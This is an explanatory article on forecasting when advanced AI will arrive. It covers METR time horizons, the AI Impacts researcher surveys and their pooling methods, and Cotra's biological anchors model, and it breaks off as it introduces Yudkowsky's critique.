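# Forecasting when advanced AI will arrive: expert judgement, explicit models, and arguments that have no numbers yet

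## Two ways to forecast when advanced AI will arrive

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence will match or exceed human ability are called AI timelines. Some forecasters give a date or a probability from their own judgement. Others calculate a date from quantities such as the growth rate of computing power. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), written for the US policy research organisation RAND, reviewed both kinds of forecast. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked it. The review covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. It found that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI's arrival in the 2030s, while the median forecast in the latest large survey of AI researchers was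 2047.

### What a timeline forecast contains

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined milestone. The milestone matters as much as the date. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone in the best-known survey, means that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it leaves out physical work. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the first is predicting when AI will have a capability and the second when it will affect the economy.

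Here is an invented forecast for some milestone, made at the end of 2026:

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 12% | 17% |
| 2029 | 10% | 27% |
| 2030 | 8% | 35% |
| 2031 | 6% | 41% |
| 2032 | 5% | 46% |
| 2033 | 4% | 50% |
| 2034–2050 | 25% | 75% |
| After 2050, or never | 25% | 100% |

The mode is the most probable year, here 2028. The median is the date by which the running total reaches 50%, here the end of 2033. So this forecaster can call 2028 the most likely year and also think it 83% likely that 2028 will end without the milestone. The median is later than the mode because the distribution is lopsided. The milestone can't arrive earlier than now, but it could be decades away, and the probability of long delays is spread thinly over many years. Forecasters call the thin ends of a distribution its tails, and the right-hand tail here holds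 a quarter of the probability.

Real forecasts show the same pattern. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a comparison of expert groups by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that as of February 2026, the pooled forecasts of users on the website Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Published AI researchers gave a 25% chance by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047.

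### Expert judgement and explicit models

Expert judgement here means a probability or date that a person gives without a stated calculation. An explicit model is a stated calculation that turns inputs into a distribution over dates.

Sarma and colleagues group forecasting methods into four families. Two of them, surveys and crowd platforms, collect judgement. Surveys reach people who know the technology, but the answers vary widely with the wording of the question. Crowd platforms react faster to news and have a good record on short, well-specified questions, but they need a milestone that someone can check, and narrower milestones tend to be reached sooner. The other two families are explicit models. Compute-centric models estimate when developers will have enough computing power to match some benchmark, often the human brain, and their inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Trend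 extrapolation assumes that a measured trend will continue unchanged.

The trend that forecasters now extend most often is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, several times each. For every AI, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human working time t. In simplified form the curve is

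p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%; with b = 1 it is a quarter of h.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do by how long they take a human who is new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. The AI usually finishes them much faster. Its chance of success varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

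*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows roughly tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubles every seven months.

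As a toy model, suppose the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and the milestone needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon must then grow by a factor of 50, which takes 5.6 doublings. It would reach 2,000 hours in July 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or in early 2030 if it doubles every seven months. If the milestone needs ten working years instead, the faster rate gives mid-2029. The arithmetic is easy to check, but METR's data don't contain the required horizon, so the forecaster has to choose it.

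*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so doublings at different time horizons need not represent equal progress.

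It is harder to tell whether the trend carries over to work that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the same update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-based estimates with data on the real work that OpenAI and Google give their own models. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A forecaster who takes this seriously will want a later date than the toy model's, but the model has no input for this evidence.

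Most forecasts combine judgement and explicit models. Modellers need judgement to estimate what nobody has measured, and people answering a survey have probably seen METR's chart.

### Four places where judgement becomes a number

Arguments such as "real work is messier than test tasks" contain no numbers. They can affect a forecast only if the forecaster converts them into a number, which can happen in four places.

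The most direct way to forecast is to state a probability. In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that one quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%. These probabilities don't show why the two groups disagree.

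Judgement can also set a parameter of a model, as it did with the 2,000 hours in the toy model. One input to Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how fast AI could speed up AI research is the rate at which AI can substitute for human researchers. Nobody has measured that rate over the range the model covers, and Sarma and colleagues list it among the uncertain parameters that dominate the output.

A forecaster with several models or groups of experts has to decide how much weight to give each one. If one model gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2035 and another gives 10%, the combined forecast is 35% with equal weights and 50% with 80% of the weight on the first model. The 80,000 Hours comparison ends with its author putting "some weight on all the groups", without giving figures, and concluding that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility. Leaving out the figures is at least candid, since Sarma and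 colleagues see no empirical basis for weighing knowledge of AI against skill at forecasting.

Last, the forecaster can run the model and then adjust its answer by judgement. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because recent progress might have been faster than the trend, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a new AI model's time horizon was already measured at about 12 hours, and she guessed that the year would end above 100, which would mean that her adjustment was in the right direction but too small.

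A forecast that has gone through this last step is called an all-things-considered forecast. The step accounts for unmodelled factors, which are things the forecaster thinks are relevant but the model does not contain. Critics object that such adjustments present a feeling as an estimate.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory has a rule for how far a piece of evidence should move a forecast. It is simplest with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4: one chance for, four against. Bayes' rule then reads

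new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

A forecaster might give 20% to AGI by 2032 and then learn that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If she thinks this news is three times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2032 as in one where it doesn't, her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or 43%. A second report with the same ratio would raise her odds to 9:4, or 69%, but only if it is separate evidence, because she would be counting the same fact twice if it used the same measurements.

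Forecasts should also change when expected evidence doesn't appear. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. Progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. That outcome has a likelihood ratio below one for the claim that progress would be very fast, so the odds of that claim should fall.

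The rule keeps the arithmetic honest, but it doesn't supply the "three times". That is judgement again, now about a narrower question.

### Calibration, scoring, and the forecast for 2050

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative, because someone can achieve it by giving the long-run average every time. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards confident forecasts that turn out to be right. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

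Cotra's January forecast implies an 80% chance that the horizon will be above 15 hours at the end of the year, a 50% chance that it will be above 24, and a 20% chance that it will be above 40. If the best models' horizon is now about 40 hours, the first two predictions have come true and score 0.04 and 0.25. If the horizon ends the year just below 40 hours, the third scores 0.04 and her average is 0.11, which is good. If it ends just above, the third scores 0.64 and her average is 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% to every question. This example is rough, partly because METR has changed its tasks since January. But one question can change the average enough that it takes many questions to tell skill from luck.

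A forecast of AGI by 2050 can't be scored until AGI arrives or 2050 passes. Even then, a single outcome is little evidence of whether 60% was a better forecast than 40%. Forecasters can be scored on nearer events, such as next year's benchmark results, but Sarma and colleagues warn that calibration on precise, short-term questions may not transfer to vague, long-term ones. They also cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed.

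Because so few forecasts can be scored, Sarma and colleagues consider particular predicted dates a weak signal. They put more trust in the trend, because surveys, markets and models have all shifted towards earlier dates over the past five years. This agreement is some evidence, but it would be stronger if the methods were independent. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them into the same errors.

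### What older research found about experts and formulas

Psychologists compared judgement with calculation long before anyone did so for AI. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions from the same facts about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the case and forms an opinion, while in statistical prediction a fixed rule, typically a weighted sum of a few facts, produces the answer. Meehl found about 20 studies, on outcomes such as whether a prisoner on parole would stay out of jail, and the experts did better in none of them. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) also opens with the parole example. By 1996 Meehl could cite 136 studies, of which at most 5% favoured the clinician, in a preface quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Extra information, such as an interview, did not give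 the experts the advantage.

In 1974, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found that formulas can beat experts even when nobody has fitted the weights to past outcomes. They used weights that were either all equal or random apart from having the right sign, and the formulas still beat the experts on average. Dawes, whose 1979 restatement made the result widely known, concluded that people are good at picking which facts matter but bad at adding them up.

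Meehl also described the best case for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema on Friday, but you know he has just broken his leg. You would be right to ignore the formula. Any factor that a model of AI progress leaves out could be a similar reason to overrule its forecast. But experts who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to do so too often, which makes their predictions less accurate overall than the formula's.

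These findings apply only partly to AI timelines. Meehl compared formulas with expert judgement on many cases whose outcomes were known, and new cases, such as the next parolee, resembled the earlier ones. AGI has never arrived, so a timeline model isn't a statistical rule in Meehl's sense. Its builders chose its structure and many of its inputs by judgement, and they have had no outcomes to correct those choices against. The finding about crude weights applies somewhat better, because those weights didn't come from outcomes either. It supports writing the considerations down and combining them by a stated rule rather than weighing them all in one's head. But Dawes and Corrigan knew which facts mattered and whether each should raise or lower the prediction, and they could check their results against what happened.

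## The AI Impacts surveys: asking thousands of researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The survey is the source of the year 2047, which reviews in 2026 still gave as the median forecast of AI researchers. Respondents spend about 15 minutes giving dates and probabilities, and they don't have to show any calculation behind them. The survey is therefore expert judgement with almost no model, and the only arithmetic is what AI Impacts does afterwards to combine the answers.

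*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first three surveys for two milestones: HLMI, which concerns every task, and "full automation of labor", which concerns every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date, all tasks (HLMI) | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
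| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecasts in the two columns are 69 years apart in the 2023 survey and further apart in the earlier ones. They should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks.

### Who answered

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people. About 15% took part. With a response rate that low, the results could be skewed if the people who didn't respond think differently from those who did.

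AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods (2025) describes what Grace's team did about this. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have less reason to join or stay away. The team sent many reminders and paid respondents, at a cost of about $100,000. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end of the survey, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

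The team also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. They also expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than everyone else, according to the preprint of the 2023 results by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), so a more representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Checks like this can't detect bias unrelated to demographics, which could arise if some researchers refuse because they think the questions are silly. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might be a tenth of the non-respondents.

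### The same question, asked in two ways

No respondent saw the whole survey. The 2023 version asked about 39 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, and each person got four of them at random. Respondents were also randomly assigned questions about human-level AI, with 1,714 people giving dates for HLMI and 774 for the automation of all occupations. Both definitions excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and concerned what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

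Respondents were also randomly split between two versions of the question. Half were asked how many years it will take until the chance of the milestone reaches 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities version). The other half were asked for the chance that the milestone will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 50 years for the occupations question (the fixed-years version). Because the split was random, the two halves should hold much the same views, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

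There was a large difference. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulated the raw answers from 2023. These are the medians for HLMI:

| Fixed-probabilities version | Median answer | Fixed-years version | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | Chance within 20 years | 30% |
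| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | Chance within 40 years | 50% |

Respondents who were asked when the chance would reach 50% said in 20 years. Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put the chance at only 30% in 20 years and 50% in 40. After AI Impacts processed the answers, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first version and 34 in the second. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally. The 2047 date in the headlines is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

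### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent supplies three points, such as 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. To get a probability for every year in between and beyond, AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to the points. This is a family of lopsided curves that start at zero and can have a long right-hand tail, which suits waiting times. The probability that the milestone arrives within t years is

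F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

where k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it in time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. A computer tries values of k and θ until it finds the pair with the smallest sum of squared differences between the curve and the respondent's three probabilities.

For the three points above, k = 1.5 and θ = 17 years work well. The curve gives 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 88% within 50, so it misses only the last point, by two percentage points. The fit is worse for other respondents, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't in general pass through three points. Adamczewski shows one person who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gives 99.98%. Respondents typed their numbers into boxes and never saw the curves, so they couldn't object to them.

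Finally, AI Impacts averages all the respondents' curves by computing the mean probability for each future year. These means form the survey's curve, and the 50% date is the year in which that curve crosses 50%.

### The mathematics of pooling

Taking the mean is only one way to pool probabilities, and the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose one researcher gives HLMI by some year a 5% chance and another gives it 50%. The mean is 27.5%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. Each probability p becomes odds o = p/(1 − p), and for n people the pooled odds are

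O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

which becomes a probability again as O/(1 + O). Here the odds are 1/19 and 1. Their product is 0.0526, its square root is 0.229, and the pooled probability is 0.229/1.229, or about 19%.

The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to extreme opinions than the mean of probabilities. If the sceptic says 0.5% instead of 5%, the mean hardly moves, from 27.5% to about 25%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 19% to 7%. If she says 0%, the mean is 25% and the geometric mean of odds is zero, whatever the other person thinks. The mean of probabilities is what you would get, on average, by picking one of the two at random and adopting their view. The geometric mean gives much more weight to the tenfold difference between 5% and 0.5%, which is appropriate if the sceptic has good reason for her confidence but not if she simply typed a small number.

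The geometric mean of odds also fits better with Bayes' rule. If both researchers see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, their probabilities rise from 5% to 14% and from 50% to 75%, and the mean of the new probabilities is 44%. But applying the same evidence to the old mean of 27.5% gives 53%. So the mean depends on whether the probabilities are pooled before or after the update, while the geometric mean of odds is 41% either way.

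Despite this, Adamczewski couldn't use it on the survey. Many respondents gave 0% or 100%, and many fitted curves come so close to these values that a computer rounds them to 0% or 100%. He tried capping the extremes, for example by turning everything below 1% into 1%, but the result depends heavily on the cap. He had to cap the probabilities at about 10% and 90% to get roughly the same result as the ordinary mean. He thought this was too severe for a survey that asks people when the probability will reach 10% and 90%.

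Averaging the years instead of the probabilities fails for a simpler reason. A forecast date can't be earlier than the present, but it has no upper limit. When respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become 90% likely, the median answer was 50 and the mean was 457,000.

The median gives the same curve whether one takes it over years or over probabilities, but it ignores how extreme the outer answers are. If three people give 2%, 5% and 50% for an early year, the median is 5% and the mean is 19%. If they give 50%, 95% and 98% for a later year, the median is 95% and the mean is 81%. The median curve therefore starts lower than the mean curve and ends higher, which makes the forecast look more certain. Adamczewski found this pattern in all six of the survey's questions about human-level AI and particular occupations.

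### Which choices moved the result

Adamczewski's reanalysis, which AI Impacts announced in December 2024, changed the method in four ways. He replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that pass through all three points. He pooled the forecasts by taking their median. He merged the questions about tasks and occupations into one forecast, weighting each equally. He also showed how widely individual respondents disagreed.

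Some of the gamma fits were terrible, but most were acceptable, so the flexible curves made almost no difference. Pooling by the median changed the ends of the curve a lot and the middle very little. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that using the median is an improvement, and says he chose it for convenience.

Adamczewski's combined forecast, which merges the two questions, gives automation of all tasks or occupations a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The original method gave HLMI a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. For all occupations, it gave 20% by 2051 and 80% by 2843. The combined median is 26 years later than the HLMI median almost entirely because it includes answers to the occupations question, which most people leave out when reporting the survey. Of the first 20 academic works that Adamczewski found citing the survey, seven reported a date for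 human-level AI. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

He argues that one number will become the headline in any case, so it should combine the answers to both questions. But if the two questions mean different things to respondents, the merged date of 2073 is not an answer to either.

His chart of the disagreement is harder to dispute. A quarter of the experts gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Earlier charts had drawn a narrow 95% confidence band around the average curve. The band shows how precisely a large sample estimates the average, but a hasty reader could mistake it for agreement among the experts. The researchers may also underestimate how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much their views on the date of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% answered "A lot".

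### Why occupations come 69 years after tasks

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation that way too. A consistent forecaster would therefore put the automation of all occupations no later than HLMI. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a review on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the contrast between the two dates makes no sense. Different people answered the two questions, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves. But they were assigned to the questions at random, which makes it very unlikely that the 774 people in one group just happened to be more sceptical than the 1,714 in the other. The gap was also over sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

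The gap is large partly because it is measured in years. The average curve for occupations is very flat, taking more than 700 years to climb from 50% to 80%, so near the middle a small change in probability moves the date by decades. This may also be why the date for occupations jumped from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116 while the HLMI date moved much less. But the gap also appears in the probabilities. When asked about fixed numbers of years, respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 55% within 40 years, and the automation of all occupations 25% within 50 years.

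Grace and colleagues say that they don't know the cause. They write that if the two questions describe the same event, the gap would seem to be a framing effect, meaning that the difference in wording produced it. They also list differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the people who answered about occupations may have allowed for wars or other catastrophes. This can't easily explain the whole gap, because to get from 55% down to 25% this way, respondents would have to believe that such a disruption is more likely than not within 50 years and that it would prevent full automation every time.

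The other listed difference is a more promising explanation. Before the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Many chose jobs in computing and mathematics, science or medicine. Full automation requires automating the hardest occupation, so thinking about a hard one should lead people to give a later date. HLMI likewise requires machines that can do the hardest task, but nobody asked those respondents to think of one. If this explanation is right, respondents thought more carefully about the answer of 2116 than the answer of 2047. The examples may also simply have made people more sceptical. AI Impacts could test this by having some respondents name the hardest task before they give a date for HLMI.

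In the preprint, Grace and colleagues add two possible explanations, based on testing the questions on people. Respondents may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. They may also give the date when employers will have replaced everyone, although the question tells them not to. In either case, the two groups would have been forecasting different things, so both dates could be sensible.

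Both versions of the years-versus-probabilities experiment use the same definition of HLMI, so a difference in substance can't explain why one gives 17 years and the other 34. Respondents must have been at least partly making up their answers when they saw the question, and a different question would have produced different answers. This isn't surprising, since they had a quarter of an hour and many had hardly thought about the subject. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter "undefined or unstable". But switching between years and probabilities only doubles the wait, whereas moving from tasks to occupations nearly quadruples it, from 24 years to 93. Respondents probably have no stable number and also read the task and occupation questions differently, but the survey doesn't show how much each contributes.

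Sarma and colleagues list the gap as one of the weaknesses of surveys. But they quote a different definition of HLMI, under which machines can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That milestone is far easier to reach than the one in the survey, so a gap of several decades would not be surprising under that definition.

A third question in the survey gives some support to the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it. If progress continues at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI. However, each researcher judged only one area, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the median one.

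### What changed between surveys

Unstable answers can still be informative when the wording stays the same, because a bias that affects every survey equally cancels out when the surveys are compared. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. The new conferences don't seem to explain these shifts, since researchers who published there gave similar answers to those from the original two. The mixture of question versions doesn't seem to explain them either, since even the later of the two 2023 figures for HLMI, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

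OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and there were many other developments, so respondents had good reason to update their forecasts. It is unclear whether they updated by the right amount. Over the same period, the dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. The smaller shift is partly to be expected, because respondents thought most of the tasks were less than ten years away, which left less room for the dates to move earlier. But the expected wait for HLMI also shrank more in proportion, by about a third. Researchers seem to have changed their minds more about the distant milestone than about the steps towards it, so their new forecasts may reflect a change of mood more than a calculation.

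The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, and AI Impacts titled the results "Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Grace doesn't consider any of these dates reliable, but defends collecting them because policy has to be based on somebody's guesses. The guesses about single tasks can at least be checked sooner. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance within ten years. The longest wait was 27 years, for solving a long-standing problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize Problem.

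## Biological anchors and base rates: models that rest on chosen weights

Forecasters who want to show how they reached a date can build a model instead of asking people. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a 169-page report with a spreadsheet that readers could change. Her model became the best-known timeline model of the early 2020s, with a median of 2052. That now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, except among people who expect today's methods to fail. Nobody can score Cotra's date yet, but six years of data are enough to check some of her inputs.

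### How the model produces a date

Cotra's milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her model answers a narrower question: when will some developer be able to afford the computation needed to train such a system? That happens in the first year t when

S(t) × P(t) × A(t) ≥ C

Here S is the money a developer will spend on one training run, P is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a dollar buys, and A is how much more efficient algorithms have become since 2020. C is the number of FLOP training would take with 2020 algorithms.

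Cotra projected the left-hand side from three trends, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) summarises. Spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years.

C was much harder to estimate, because nobody had trained a transformative system. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to make one. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, each of which fires about once a second, so it does very roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. She assumed that an artificial network would be ten times less efficient and need 10^16 FLOP per second. She then used the computation spent on training earlier AI systems to estimate that training a network of this size would take about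 H × 10^30 FLOP.

H is the "effective horizon", the amount of experience, in seconds, needed to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be years for running a company. METR's time horizon is a different measure, which describes finished systems. Cotra had no way to measure H, so she built three anchors from three ranges of possible values, and added three more from other biological comparisons.

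| Anchor | Median FLOP to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
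| Evolution: what all animals' nervous systems ever computed | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

These are the weights in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander's first post on the model. Epoch AI swaps two of them, giving 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one.

The evolution anchor assumes that the average animal is a nematode worm, whose brain does 10^5 FLOP per second. It multiplies that rate by 10^20 animals alive at any time and 10^16 seconds of animal life. The initial estimate for the lifetime anchor was much lower than the one in the table. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds does 10^24 FLOP, only slightly more than OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. If that were enough, transformative AI should nearly have arrived already, so Cotra raised the estimate and gave the anchor little weight.

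The weighted model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It left out data shortages, unreliable systems and regulation, which could cause delays, and cheaper routes to transformative AI, which could bring the date forward. Cotra judged that these roughly cancelled out and rounded the median from 2052 to 2050. She thought a reasonable person's median could be as early as 2040 or as late as 2080. She released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), warning that the estimates were "very much in flux".

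### How much a weight matters

A simplified version of the model shows how the weights determine the median. It spreads the weight of each neural network anchor evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over the range its horizons imply: 10^30 to 10^33 FLOP for short horizons, 10^33 to 10^36 for medium and 10^36 to 10^39 for long. It treats the other anchors as single points. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together supply 35% of the probability. Reaching 50% takes another 15 points, which is half of the medium-horizon weight, so the median requirement is in the middle of the medium-horizon range, at about 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

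Moving ten points of weight from the long horizon to the short one gives the three anchors that require the least computation 45% of the weight. The median requirement falls tenfold, to about 3 × 10^33, but the median date moves only two and a half to four years earlier. While spending, prices and algorithms are all improving at Cotra's rates, the computation a developer can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold about every two and a half years. After spending reaches its ceiling, a tenfold increase takes about four years.

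The weight on "none of these" has more effect. A sceptic who raises it from 10% to 40%, and shrinks the other weights in proportion, gets a median requirement of 10^38 FLOP, which delays the date by about 14 years. If she raises it above 50%, the model has no median date.

Alexander tried a larger change in the real spreadsheet. He altered the weights, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth of Cotra's, assumed slower economic growth and slower falls in price, and made algorithms improve faster. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. He said the changes "don't really do much", and was uneasy that such different methods kept giving dates near 2050, close to other people's forecasts.

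### Cotra's revision in 2022

Two years later, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, a date she had earlier considered the earliest plausible median. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. Her odds went from 15:85 to 35:65, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about three.

The most important reason was that she had lowered her bar for what the system must be able to do. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. Now she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon automate the rest. If AI researchers needed ten years to build an artificial scientist, and AI made them ten times faster, they would need only one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model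 than automating all of them.

This change also led Cotra to put more weight on short horizons. She had given weight to long ones because she expected that a transformative system would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which might take very long training episodes. A system that speeds up AI research could work without learning so efficiently, since it can learn from the huge amount of existing code. She also added a case in which scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain is enough.

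She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Three corrections, by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, raised her estimate about ninefold. She also moved her forecast earlier because deep learning had kept improving with scale, AI had passed some benchmarks sooner than forecasters expected, and profits from AI might pay for faster research. Only the price correction replaced a wrong number with a better one. The main reason for the ten-year shift was a change in what she was forecasting, so part of the shift is not evidence about whether AI was progressing faster than she had thought.

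Cotra called putting numbers on timelines "a kind of insane and stressful exercise". She suspected that she was revising her forecast too little, since a big change would make her earlier view look unreasonable, but also that she was revising it too much, since most of her friends expected AI soon. Readers noticed that her new cumulative probability rose by nearly four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only one point a year until 2050. She replied that a peak in the yearly probability could make sense, because spending can't keep growing so fast, but that the details might change if she thought about it more.

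### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's defence

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued that no choice of weights could make the method work. He began with a similar forecast from 1988, in which the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain does 10^13 operations per second, projected that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010, and concluded that strong AI would arrive around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive.

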